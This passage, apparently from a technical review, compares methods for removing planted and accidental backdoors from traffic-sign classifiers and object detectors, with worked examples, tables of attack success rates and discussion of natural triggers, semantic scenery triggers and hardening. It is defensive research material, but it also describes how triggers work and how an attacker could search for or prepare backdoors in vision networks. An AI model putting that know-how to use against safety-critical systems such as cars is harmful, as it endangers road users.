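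Now let ε be 0.5. The change that raises the score fastest is proportional to the weights, so δ = (0.14, 0.48), with more than three times as much yellow as shape. The yield sign becomes (−0.86, 0.48) and scores 2.2, which the classifier converts into a probability of 0.90 for "stop". The correct value is 0, so the error is 0.90. With a learning rate of 2, the new weights are

shape: 2.8 + 2 × 0.90 × 0.86 = 4.35
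yellow: 9.6 − 2 × 0.90 × 0.48 = 8.74

The yield sign with the real patch now scores −4.35 + 8.74 = 4.39 instead of 6.8, so the classifier still labels it "stop". After nine such steps, each with a newly computed δ, the score is −0.2 and the classifier labels the sign correctly. Nine steps of plain fine-tuning would have left the score at 6.1.

The search never used the trigger, yet the perturbations it found were mostly yellow. Like Neural Cleanse, the search relies on the backdoor being the easiest way to make the network give a wrong answer, but the perturbation doesn't have to look like the trigger or fit a fixed mask. It only has to have a similar effect inside the network.

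The example also shows how the repair can fall short. After nine steps, the weight on yellow is still 7.1, and the classifier resists the patch mainly because the weight on shape has grown to 7.3. It would still label a blurred yield sign with a shape value of −0.5 and a yellow patch as "stop", with a score of about 3.4. A real network has far more inputs, but a distant or dirty sign could plausibly cause the same problem.

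As with trigger reconstruction, the search may find ordinary weaknesses instead of the backdoor, and training against them often lowers accuracy. Two methods are designed to steer the search towards the backdoor.

I-BAU, the method introduced in "Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient", computes a single perturbation δ for all the pictures. This favours triggers over adversarial perturbations that fool the network on only one picture. When I-BAU updates the weights, it also estimates how the best δ would change in response, which is what "implicit hypergradient" refers to.

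Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) allows a different perturbation δ for each picture and compares the original network with the one under repair. It concentrates on perturbed pictures that both networks put into the same wrong class. Triggered pictures fit this description as long as the backdoor survives, because both networks put them into the target class. Training on these shared mistakes should therefore stop the two networks from making the same errors. Separate perturbations also suit triggers that vary from picture to picture.

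When Min and colleagues tested I-BAU with about 390 clean pictures, it lowered one sign classifier's accuracy from 98.62 to about 8 percent, while the ASR stayed at 97.69 percent. SAU had the best traffic-sign results of any method in a 2025 comparison, but it used five times as many pictures. No test has compared both methods on the same sign networks with the same data, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the data.

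### Flat minima and shifted features

FT-SAM disturbs the weights where adversarial fine-tuning disturbs the pictures. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training technique with the objective

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ]

where L is the loss on clean pictures and ε is now a change to the weights, no larger than ρ. Each step first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. It computes the gradient there, returns to the starting point and applies that gradient. This favours flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

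The extra disturbance in FT-SAM is meant to move the network out of the attacker's solution, which plain fine-tuning would barely leave. But the disturbance comes from the gradient on clean pictures, which is zero for the weights of a neuron that those pictures never activate. FT-SAM can affect such a neuron only indirectly, by changing earlier layers until clean pictures activate it. If this doesn't happen, FT-SAM misses the neuron, just as plain fine-tuning would.

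Feature shift tuning (FST) forces a larger change. It resets the last layer and fine-tunes the whole network with the loss

(loss on clean pictures) + α · (w · w_orig)

while holding the length of w constant. The second term penalises a new last layer that resembles the old one. To keep its accuracy, the network must then adjust its features to suit the new layer, which should break the path from the trigger to the target class. ULRL applies much the same idea, but only to the outputs that it has flagged. FST resets all 43 outputs of a sign classifier, and the clean pictures have to restore all of them. This probably explains its loss of 9.1 points when it had only about 390 pictures.

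### Learned pruning masks

Fine-pruning treats low activity as a sign that a neuron belongs to the backdoor. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) instead learn which parts of the network to remove. Applying their mask gives a version of the network that should recognise signs without the backdoor, and applying the inverse mask gives a version that should keep the backdoor.

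For each part of the network, the method learns a value a, which assigns the part to one version or the other, and a value s, which allows both versions to share it. Both lie between 0 and 1. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* defines the mask and its inverse as

mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s · σ(k(0.5 − a))
inverse = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s · σ(k(a − 0.5))

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and k sets how steep it is. With k = 10, this gives:

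| a | s | Mask | Inverse | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Needed for ordinary signs only |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Needed for the backdoor only |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Needed for both |

The two values always add up to 1 + s. When s is 0 and k is very large, every part belongs to exactly one version.

The training alternates between using the inverse network to compute a candidate trigger for each clean picture and adjusting the mask so that the cleaned network resists these triggers and still recognises ordinary pictures. Because the inverse network concentrates the suspected backdoor, its weak points should resemble the attacker's trigger more closely than the full network's do. The approach fails if the two tasks share most of their neurons, as in the pruning-aware attack on fine-pruning, because s would then keep those neurons in both networks.

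Dunnett and colleagues report that their method still works well with little clean data and beats earlier pruning methods, but is only competitive with the best fine-tuning methods. They also report that it is particularly good at restoring the correct class on pictures with the trigger. An ASR that counts only the target class doesn't measure this, because it doesn't count pictures misclassified into other classes.

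### No method wins everywhere

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful recent comparison. They tested eight existing methods and one of their own against six attacks, giving each method clean data equal to 5 percent of the training set, or about 1,960 pictures for the German signs.

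Their own method computes a perturbation in the network's last inner layer instead of the picture. The outputs depend on this layer through one set of weights, so the smallest perturbation has an exact solution. For a class k, the method looks for the shortest vector s that satisfies

(w_k − w_j) · (s + h_i) ≥ 0

for every other class j and every clean picture i. Here h_i holds the activations of the last inner layer for picture i, and w_k and w_j are the weights into the outputs for classes k and j. The condition means that adding the same s to every picture's activations moves all of them into class k. For each j, only the picture that is hardest to move matters, so a sign classifier has 42 conditions per class, however many pictures the defender has.

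The backdoor should make the target class unusually easy to reach, so Iwahana and colleagues compare the lengths of the classes' vectors and flag any class whose vector is more than two standard deviations shorter than average. On the German signs, the target class's vector was 2.7 to 4.7 standard deviations shorter than average in the six backdoored networks, compared with 1.5 for the shortest vector in a clean network. They then fine-tune the network to give the correct label whether or not the target class's vector is added to its activations.

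The identification step mattered less than one might expect. When Iwahana and colleagues skipped it and used the vector of a random class in each training step, the average ASR on the German signs was 4.24 percent, compared with 2.39 percent for the full method, and accuracy was almost the same.

The table gives the ASRs on the German signs after the main fine-tuning repairs, in percent:

| Attack and trigger | Fine-pruning | FT-SAM | FST | SAU | Iwahana and colleagues |
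|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a stamped sunflower | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 6.78 |
| Trojan, a small cut-out sunflower | 99.99 | 43.53 | 95.40 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Blend, a faint cartoon over the picture | 97.84 | 60.78 | 17.73 | 0.40 | 7.06 |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 10.79 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| IAB, a different trigger per picture | 75.58 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Lira, a learned, nearly invisible change | 7.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
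| **Average ASR** | **65.36** | **34.09** | **35.53** | **0.09** | **2.39** |
| **Average clean accuracy (94.23 before)** | **94.83** | **94.57** | **89.68** | **92.85** | **93.94** |

FT-SAM and FST almost completely removed the effect of the three subtle triggers but left the stamped sunflower 100 percent effective. This is a problem for carmakers because, of the six triggers, a stamped picture is the most like a sticker on a real sign. One explanation is that a warp or a faint overall change alters features that the network also uses for ordinary signs, so retraining on clean pictures can remove its effect. A conspicuous patch can instead depend on separate neurons that this retraining might not change.

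Fine-pruning raised the clean accuracy of the network with the stamped-sunflower backdoor from 95.08 to 95.31 percent but left the backdoor fully working. A defender who could measure only clean accuracy would have had no sign that the repair had failed.

On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning again left the BadNets ASR at 100 percent but lowered that of WaNet to 0.79 percent. FT-SAM, which did badly against stickers on the German signs, had the best overall result on CIFAR-10, with an average ASR of 2.02 percent and a loss of less than 1 point of accuracy. SAU reached 1.14 percent but lost almost 4 points. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method of Iwahana and colleagues performed best.

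They rank the methods by a combined score. The printed formula is garbled, but the values fit the usual definition:

(drop in ASR − drop in accuracy + 1) / 2

A repair that does nothing scores 50 percent, so scores in the fifties are very poor. On the German signs, SAU averaged 98.62 percent and the new method 98.00, although the paper claims that its method scores substantially higher than its rivals there.

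The score also weights a point of accuracy and a point of ASR equally, which may not suit a car. SAU lost 6.9 points of accuracy on the network with the Lira backdoor, and those errors would occur on ordinary signs every day, even if no one ever attacked the car.

The settings of a comparison can matter as much as the methods. Min and colleagues found that fine-pruning reduced the ASR of BadNets on their German sign classifier to 0.00 percent with a fifth of the clean data, while FST reduced it to 0.08 percent. Their trigger and their training and pruning details differed from those of Iwahana and colleagues, who set the pruning ratio to 0.2, presumably 20 percent of the neurons. In the original tests of fine-pruning, the backdoors survived until at least 68 percent were removed. Fine-pruning might have done better with a higher ratio, but a defender has to choose the ratio without seeing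 the ASR, so this sensitivity is a weakness of the method.

The amount of clean data can also matter. With 1 percent of the training data, the method of Iwahana and colleagues lowered the ASR on the German signs to zero but also lowered accuracy from 94.23 to 70.17 percent. The defender can detect this failure by measuring accuracy.

### Choosing a method

For a defender with about 2,000 clean sign pictures, the evidence is strongest for SAU, followed by the method of Iwahana and colleagues if SAU lowers accuracy too much. With only a few hundred pictures, ULRL has the strongest traffic-sign results, and *Selective Amnesia* is a fast alternative. The 2025 comparison is a better guide than the older results to how well fine-pruning, FT-SAM and FST work on German signs with that much data. It doesn't include ULRL or *Selective Amnesia*, so nobody has shown how these two compare with SAU under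 equal conditions.

The table gives the number of images used in the German sign tests. Where the papers don't report running times for these tests, the amount of compute is an estimate based on the number of calculations per training step.

| Method | Clean pictures | Computing cost | Triggers | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 3,900 | Lowest | Unreliable for all kinds | Usually small |
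| Fine-pruning | 390 to 3,900 | 12 to 83 minutes | Removes some warps and invisible changes, unreliable for patches and blends | −0.4 to +0.6 points on average |
| *Selective Amnesia* | 3,900, fewer with some loss | 4 to 40 minutes | Removed reflections and a pixel pattern, few other kinds tested on signs | −0.4 to −2.3 points |
| ULRL | 390 | Slightly above plain fine-tuning | Removed eight kinds, untested with many target classes | −1.0 point on average |
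| I-BAU | 390, apparently too few | Several times plain fine-tuning | Unreliable with so little data | −41 points on average |
| SAU | 1,960 | Several times plain fine-tuning | Removed all six kinds | −1.4 points on average, −6.9 at worst |
| FT-SAM | 1,960 | About twice plain fine-tuning | Removes subtle triggers, can miss patches and blends | +0.3 points on average |
| FST | 390 to 1,960 | Close to plain fine-tuning | Removes subtle triggers, unreliable for patches | −4.6 points with 1,960 pictures, −9.1 with 390 |
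| Invertible masks | Few, according to Dunnett and colleagues | Several times plain fine-tuning | Those that small changes to a picture can imitate | Competitive with the best fine-tuning, according to Dunnett and colleagues |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 1,960 | Plain fine-tuning plus a short calculation per class | Removed subtle triggers, left up to 7 percent ASR for patches and blends, assumes one target class | −0.3 points with 1,960 pictures, −24 with 390 |

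## Accidental backdoors and their repair

Ordinary training can leave two different faults in a network, and papers call both natural or unintentional backdoors. One is a correlation the network learned from its training data, so that, for example, a rural background makes it output "wild animal crossing". The other is a small fixed pattern that makes the network assign most pictures to one class, although no training picture contained the pattern. The masks that ABS found in the clean traffic-sign networks of Dhonthi and colleagues may well be such patterns.

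The two faults need different repairs. A defender who suspects the rural background can photograph signs in the countryside. To repair a fault triggered by a pattern, the defender first has to compute the pattern from the network.

### How a network learns the background

A correlation is spurious if a feature tends to occur with a label but is unrelated to the label's meaning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives two origins for such correlations. Some exist in the world. Wild-animal signs, for example, stand mostly in the countryside. Others come from the way people collected the data. If one car with one camera had recorded all the stop signs, the tint of that camera's pictures would predict "stop". Collecting more pictures with other cars would weaken the link between tint and label, but weakening the link between wild-animal signs and the countryside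 would require someone to look for such signs elsewhere.

*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) lists several hypotheses for why a network would use the background when the sign itself is in the picture. The most common is that the proper features only partly predict the label. In a coarse picture of a distant sign, the deer may be a grey blob while the field behind it is still plainly green. Another is that networks tend to learn simple features over complicated ones, even when the complicated ones predict better, and "green" is simpler than the outline of a deer. How many pictures show the correlation also matters, because if most of them do, relying on it removes most of the training error.

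Here is an example with invented counts, for a network that distinguishes only two signs:

| Sign | Background | Test pictures | Errors | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Countryside | 950 | 10 | 98.9 |
| Wild animals | Town | 50 | 30 | 40.0 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Town | 960 | 8 | 99.2 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Countryside | 40 | 26 | 35.0 |
| **Both** | **Both** | **2,000** | **74** | **96.3** |

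On a country road, the network mistakes 65 percent of pedestrian-crossing signs for wild-animal warnings. This is the attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor whose trigger is the countryside. Neither the network's overall accuracy of 96.3 percent nor its accuracy on each class (96.0 percent on wild animals and 96.6 percent on pedestrian crossings) reveals the fault. Even a program that ignored the sign and looked only at the background would get 950 + 960 = 1,910 of the 2,000 pictures right, or 95.5 percent, which is only slightly less than the network's accuracy.

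*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes a general form of the same problem, in which average accuracy can be high while accuracy on some subgroups is unacceptably low. In the example, the defender has an advantage over someone facing an unknown sticker, because the trigger is already in the clean set, in 40 pictures of crossings. The defender can measure the ASR once they think to sort the pictures by background.

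### What has been measured

Published measurements of such shortcuts in real driving data seem to be scarce. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) built driving tasks with deliberate correlations in the Carla simulator. In one task, traffic is heavier in brighter conditions during training, so a program could learn to treat daylight as a sign of many cars. In the test, traffic is heavy in the evening and the roads are empty by day. In another task, pedestrians cross only when the light allows it during training but cross on red in the test. A car could plausibly have these faults, but because the correlations were built in, the tasks don't show how often real driving data contains them.

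The best-known numbers come from Waterbirds, a data set of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a network on it in the ordinary way. The network was 93.6 percent accurate overall and 74.9 percent accurate on the worst of the four groups. When they left out the 240 pictures with mismatched backgrounds, 5 percent of the training set, accuracy on the worst group fell to 33.4 percent.

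Large general-purpose models are also vulnerable. Roder and Schweighofer tested three on the same task without further training, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 31.5 to 70.6 percent. The best of the three had instructions to ignore the background.

### Repairing a correlation

The repair consists mostly of sorting and collecting pictures:

1. List the contexts that might matter, such as background, weather, time of day, camera and region, and label the clean pictures with them.
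2. Count the errors for every combination of sign and context, as in the table above.
3. Collect more pictures of the rare combinations, or make them artificially.
4. Give every combination the same total weight in the loss.
5. Retrain the whole network or only its last layer, and count the errors again on pictures that took no part in the retraining.

For the fourth step, each picture gets the weight

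N / (G × n)

where N is the number of pictures, G is the number of combinations and n is the number of pictures in this picture's combination. If the retraining pictures had the same proportions as in the example, a rural pedestrian crossing would get a weight of 2,000 / (4 × 40) = 12.5, and a rural wild-animal sign a weight of 2,000 / (4 × 950) = 0.53. Each combination then counts for a quarter of the loss. The program that looks only at the background now gets half of the weighted pictures wrong, so relying on the background no longer pays.

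Giving pictures more weight doesn't add variety to the training data. The German sign benchmark has 30 pictures of each physical sign, so 40 pictures of rural crossings might show just two signposts. If each picture had a weight of 12.5, the network could lower its loss by memorising those two signposts and still fail on others. This is a reason to collect new pictures before increasing the weights of old ones.

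Retraining only the last layer takes little compute. It assumes that the network already detects both the sign and the background but weights the background too heavily in its output. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the standard method of this type, keeps the inner layers fixed and trains a new last layer on pictures that contain every combination of sign and background equally often. Group DRO retrains the whole network and at each stage concentrates on the combination with the highest loss. Both need pictures with context labels. AFR is for a defender who doesn't have these labels or doesn't know which context to label. It also retrains only the last layer, but gives more weight to the pictures on which the original network did badly, because those are likely to be the exceptions.

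Roder and Schweighofer compared these methods on Waterbirds, with and without the pictures that break the correlation:

| Method | Worst group with exceptions in training (%) | Worst group without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Ordinary training with heavily altered pictures | 74.3 | 15.9 |
| AFR | 78.6 | 22.2 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Background swapping | above 92.7 | 92.2 |

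DFR did very well when it had exceptions to learn from, such as waterbirds on land. Without them, DFR, AFR and Group DRO all did worse than doing nothing. If every waterbird is on water, no weighting of the pictures can train the network to rely on the bird rather than the background.

Background swapping, the method of Roder and Schweighofer, creates its own exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background. A small network learns to separate birds from their surroundings, using only 287 pictures in which people marked the bird. The method cuts out every bird, fills the hole with an image generator, and pastes the birds onto backgrounds taken at random from both classes. A new classifier then trains on these images. The choice of filling hardly matters, since even scrambled pixels gave good results.

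Cutting out traffic signs should be easier than cutting out birds because signs have known outlines. The method also rotates objects before pasting them, which would need changing because a "turn left" sign rotated far enough has another meaning. A more serious concern is that the birds in Waterbirds are themselves pasted onto their backgrounds. This gives a method that trains on pasted birds an advantage it wouldn't have with photographs of real signs, where the light on the sign matches the light on the background. The comparison also trains new classifiers on the full training data, so it is an open question whether swapping works as well when a defender fine-tunes a finished sign classifier on 2,000 clean pictures.

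### Patterns that nobody put in the data

A pattern can act as a trigger even if it never occurred in the training data, because many weak effects add up. Suppose that a network's preference for "bird" over the correct class were a weighted sum of the pixel values. A patch of 22 × 22 pixels contains 22 × 22 × 3 = 1,452 colour values. If the typical weight is 0.01, and someone shifts every value by 0.5 in the direction that favours "bird", the preference rises by 1,452 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 7.26. This changes the output for every picture on which the correct class leads by less than 7.26. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because no training picture contains the patch, so the patch never causes an error that training could correct.

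Real networks aren't simple sums, so the patch's effect varies from picture to picture, but the principle holds well enough for a search to succeed. The weights come from real features of the class, and some patterns still resemble such a feature, like the wing that Neural Cleanse found for "airplane". A learned correlation also starts from a feature that goes with a class, but it takes effect in ordinary photographs. The pattern a search finds is an exaggerated mixture of features, and it appears on a road only if someone computes and prints it.

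Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, made the largest study of such patterns. They define a backdoor by four properties and leave open where it came from:

- The network is accurate on ordinary pictures.
- Pictures with the trigger end up in the target class.
- The same trigger, meaning one fixed way of changing a picture, works on most pictures of the class under attack.
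- A person still recognises the picture with the trigger on it.

A computer can't check what a person would recognise, so in practice Tao and colleagues replace the last property with a limit on the size of the change. They measure a patch by the number of pixels it changes. A colour filter changes every pixel, so for filters they compare the internal features that a separate network computes for the original and filtered pictures.

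These patterns are closely related to universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a clean network on many images, which Gao and colleagues call "ghost" backdoors. Tao and colleagues distinguish the two because universal perturbations are usually limited to pixel changes too small for people to notice, while their own definition also allows conspicuous patches, reflections and filters. Their definition also requires the pattern to lead to a particular class, which a universal perturbation doesn't have to do. One could equally call the patterns an extended family of universal perturbations, but they can be used like a planted backdoor under either name.

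The study covered 56 networks from public collections: 40 for images, 14 for text and two for analysing program code. In a VGG16 image classifier, Tao and colleagues found a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture that caused the network to assign 93.82 percent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to one class. A backdoor that other researchers had planted in an ImageNet network needed a patch covering 4.6 percent. On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the best patch across the target classes they tried had an average ASR of 88 percent, and the best colour filter 68 percent. Slight warping of the picture was the only attack that failed, with 32 percent.

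In total, they report finding 315 natural backdoors with the new detectors, while the best of three existing scanners found 65. The comparison is unfair to the older scanners because they search only for patches, while the new detectors also search for filters, reflections and other changes. Some of the new finds are also weak evidence of a fault. One type of trigger, which replaces half of a picture with half of a picture from another class, succeeded almost 100 percent of the time, but a person might also hesitate to classify a picture that is half frog and half airplane.

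Tao and colleagues attribute accidental backdoors mainly to the training data. They computed triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70 percent on those networks. Changing the batch size, learning rate and other training settings had less effect, and the triggers kept an ASR of about 50 percent or more.

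This shows that networks trained on the same pictures share weaknesses. It doesn't fully establish that the pictures cause them, because the networks have much else in common and the experiment didn't train the same designs on different data for comparison. The design also has some influence, since triggers computed on one family of designs worked less well on others.

### False alarms in TrojAI

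The TrojAI programme tried to measure how often natural patterns make a clean network look backdoored. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" suggests somebody intended the fault. They treated a clean network in the contests as a candidate for a natural vulnerability if no more than half of the teams' best detectors had classified it correctly.

In most rounds, 4 to 14 percent of the clean networks were candidates. Even among the rounds with artificial traffic signs on background scenes, the share ranged from 14 percent in the first round to one of 108 networks in the eleventh.

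Reese and colleagues then compared the candidates with thousands of random selections of networks from the same round to find what the candidates had in common. In a round on text reviews, half of the candidates had trained on the same one of 11 data sets. This is consistent with the data causing the backdoors, but the detectors may instead have worked poorly on that data set. In two rounds, the candidates had received, on average, stronger adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures or texts altered to fool it.

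This is odd, because adversarial training should make a network harder to fool. When Tao and colleagues examined image classifiers with very strong adversarial training, the patches needed to fool them were so large that they no longer counted as backdoors. One explanation is that adversarial training makes the detectors less reliable without making the network more vulnerable. A false alarm is therefore poor evidence of a natural pattern, and Reese and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether the candidates contain any.

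### Hardening a network against patterns

Adversarial training can remove natural patterns, but it lowers accuracy. The ImageNet classifier that resisted the patches was 56 percent accurate, compared with 76 percent for an ordinary one. Model hardening is a more targeted form of adversarial training that trains the network only against patterns that work on many pictures at once.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DECK*, explain it with the idea of class distance, the size of the smallest change that moves most pictures of one class into another. A backdoor, planted or natural, is an unusually short distance. MOTH, a hardening method for patches, tries to lengthen all the distances:

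1. Pick two classes, for example "yield" and "stop".
2. Use the Neural Cleanse search to find one small pattern that turns yield signs into "stop" and another that turns stop signs into "yield".
3. Stamp each pattern on the pictures it was computed for, keep the correct labels, and train on them.
4. Compute new patterns for the changed network and continue, choosing the pair of classes whose distance promises to grow most.

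The last step saves a lot of time, because 43 sign classes form 903 pairs. The main difference from Neural Cleanse's retraining is that MOTH treats every pair as a possible weakness instead of first looking for a suspicious class. This makes sense for natural patterns because they can cause misclassification into any class.

Tao, Wang and colleagues put their own detectors into MOTH and hardened one CIFAR-10 network twice, once against patches and once against filter-like changes. After each hardening they searched the network again for triggers of several types. The table gives the ASRs of the best triggers they found, in percent:

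| Trigger type | Original network | Hardened against patches | Hardened against filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 95.0 | 26.9 | 82.1 |
| Patch that moves and changes with the picture | 75.4 | 11.5 | 52.9 |
| Half of another picture | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Colour filter | 47.6 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Change of style, such as sunrise colours | 89.9 | 73.3 | 35.8 |
| **Clean accuracy** | **93.1** | **91.0** | **92.0** |

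The hardening worked against the kind of trigger it trained on and much less against the other kind. The paper reports an accuracy loss of under 2 percent, but with patches the loss was 2.03 points. A defender would presumably want both kinds of protection, and the paper doesn't test them together. Searching again after the repair is a better check than retrying the old patterns, although the new search misses the same kinds of triggers as the search that produced the training pictures.

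*DECK* handles filter-like changes by training on generated pictures, much as MARTINI does. Across 50 networks with planted backdoors of this type, it lowered the average ASR from 99.06 to 1.94 percent. It also eliminated the false alarms that a leading TrojAI detector had raised on clean networks. Tao and colleagues conclude that if publishers hardened all their networks, clean ones would no longer contain short distances, and a planted backdoor would be much easier to spot.

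### Triggers made of ordinary scenery

An attacker can also plant a correlation by changing only labels, as in the cloudy-weather example. This produces a semantic backdoor, whose trigger occurs naturally in some pictures. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, planted two of these in classifiers for German signs. In one network, "turn left" signs with a dark background became "speed limit 20". In the other, "keep left" signs with a dark background became "end of speed limit". Both networks had a clean accuracy of 97 to 98 percent.

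Objects that could serve as triggers are easy to find in public data. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear with many others. They linked object classes that appear in the same pictures and picked the best-connected ones as triggers. In Open Images, jeans appear with skateboards, guitars and motorcycles, so an attacker could relabel those pictures to make jeans the trigger. Wenger and colleagues call the results "natural backdoor datasets", but the backdoor exists only after somebody has changed the labels. An accidental correlation instead arises from an object that appears mostly with a single class, as fields do with wild-animal signs. A defender with the training data could search for such objects by counting how often they appear with each class.

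Planted scenery is a useful test for this section, because it combines an attacker with a trigger that looks just like an accidental one. The scanners did badly. Neural Cleanse passed both sign networks as clean. K-Arm, its faster successor, raised an alarm on both but named the wrong classes, and it also raised one on a clean sign network. The repairs gave mixed results:

| Repair | "Turn left" ASR (%) | "Keep left" ASR (%) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
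|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 90 | – |
| DFR (new last layer) | 3 | 100 | −0.1 and −5.8 |
| MOTH (hardening against patches) | 100 | 0 | −21.3 and −26.2 |
| Neural attention distillation | 7 | 30 | −0.1 and +0.1 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0 | 0 | −5.1 and −1.0 |
| SODA | 0 | 0 | −0.3 and −0.2 |

MOTH ruined both networks and removed only one of the backdoors. This is unsurprising, since no small patch can turn a bright background into a dark one. DFR removed one backdoor almost completely and made the other slightly stronger. Sun and colleagues assume that the defender's clean set may not contain the trigger, so the setting resembles the Waterbirds test without exceptions, where DFR also failed.

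To find a backdoor's target class, SODA adds a small amount to the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer and measures how much every class output changes. For most classes, these changes form similar profiles across the neurons. The target class stands out because neurons that detect other features, such as a dark background, also increase its output. In a digit classifier with a backdoor, the target class's profile had a correlation of 0.45 with the average of the others, while the remaining classes had correlations between 0.60 and 0.74.

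SODA then looks for the class under attack by finding the one whose clean pictures already produce an unusually high output for the target class. It alters pictures of that class until the network outputs the target class. It then retrains only the weights connected to the suspicious neurons, using the altered pictures with their correct labels and some clean pictures.

The results are excellent, but they cover only two sign networks. The claim that no existing method is effective is overstated, because adversarial neuron pruning also removed both backdoors. Nobody has tried SODA on a correlation that arose by accident. It might do worse there, because a network that relies a little on the background for all 43 signs would have no single class that stands out.

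### Does it matter whether someone planted it?

There is a good case that a backdoor's origin doesn't matter for retraining, and the trigger's appearance seems to be a better guide to the repair. Whether the backdoor is accidental or planted, the network learned a rule because it lowered the loss, and the remedy is to retrain it on pictures in which the rule gives the wrong answer. Dhonthi and colleagues use the same loop for both kinds. *DECK* makes no distinction either, and hardening worked on both natural and planted triggers. The sign networks of Sun and colleagues also fit this view, because hardening failed on scenery that an attacker had planted, as one would expect it to fail on scenery that got in by accident.

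Tao, Wang and colleagues, however, found that fine-pruning removed hardly any natural patterns. Adversarial neuron pruning and neural attention distillation did no better. The two pruning methods look for neurons that serve the backdoor and little else. A planted patch often has such neurons, but a natural pattern works through features that the network needs for its ordinary task, so there is little to prune.

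Fine-tuning on the clean set could also strengthen an accidental backdoor. If the defender drove on the same sort of roads as those in the training data, the clean pictures probably contain the same accidental correlation. Each rural picture of a wild-animal sign would then reinforce the network's association between fields and that sign, and accuracy on the clean set would rise as the fault grew worse. A planted sticker doesn't occur in the defender's pictures, so fine-tuning on them at worst leaves that backdoor as it was.

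Outside the retraining, it matters a good deal whether the backdoor was accidental or planted. If a supplier trained on unbalanced data, the question is whether it tested its product properly. If an attacker poisoned the data, there may be a crime to investigate, and the carmaker should keep the original weights as evidence before repairing the network. The labels behind an accidental correlation are correct, so the pictures remain usable once examples of the rare combinations are added. After a poisoning, every other label from the same source is suspect.

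An attacker who plants a backdoor can also prepare for the repair, for example by planting a second trigger or by hiding the backdoor in neurons that pruning spares. An accidental backdoor has no such preparation, but an attacker can still exploit it. Tao, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has a copy of a clean network and a few hundred pictures, and who searches for a natural pattern instead of planting one. This attacker can repeat the search on the repaired network once it is in the cars.

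The defender may never learn whether a backdoor was planted or accidental, since the pictures and labels alone don't show how a feature got there. An attack is likely if a yellow square triggers the label "stop", but a dark background that triggers "speed limit 20" could come from either an attacker or careless labelling. Only the history of the data can show which.

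## Repairing object detectors, lane finders and planners

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, a lane finder outputs a curve, and a planner outputs a path. A backdoor can make a detector miss a pedestrian or misclassify one sign as another, or make a lane finder bend the lane towards oncoming traffic. Some of these effects involve no target class, so methods that search class by class don't apply to them.

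### From one class to many boxes

A detector starts with many candidate predictions, each with a box and a score between 0 and 1 for every class. It drops candidates whose highest score is below a threshold τ. It then removes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one, which is called non-maximum suppression (NMS). The remaining boxes are its detections.

A backdoor can interfere with this process in several ways:

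- Misclassification: the score for the attacker's class rises above τ on an object with the trigger.
- Disappearance: all class scores for the object fall below τ, so the detector reports nothing there.
- Generation: the detector reports an object where there is only background.
- Scene-wide effects: one trigger disturbs the detections of everything in the picture.

The usual measure of a detector on clean pictures is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, average precision summarises what fraction of the reported boxes are right as the detector lowers its threshold to find more objects, and mAP is the mean over the classes. A box counts as right if its class is correct and its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*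 (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) measures how a repair affects clean performance by dividing the clean mAP after the repair by the clean mAP before it. A ratio of 0.95 means that the detector lost a twentieth of its mAP.

They also report the true detection rate (TDR), the share of objects with the trigger that the detector still finds and classifies correctly, at an IoU of 0.5. Suppose 100 stop signs have a sticker that makes the detector output "speed limit". After one repair, the detector labels 5 of them "speed limit" and 90 "stop sign", and misses 5. After another, it labels 5 "speed limit" and 20 "stop sign", and misses 75. The attack success rate (ASR) is 5 percent after either repair, but the TDR is 90 percent after the first and 20 percent after the second. ASR and TDR can also both be high, because some backdoors add a box with the wrong class and leave the correct one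 in place. A disappearance attack succeeds when the detector misses the object, so its ASR is 1 − TDR.

### Scanning a detector

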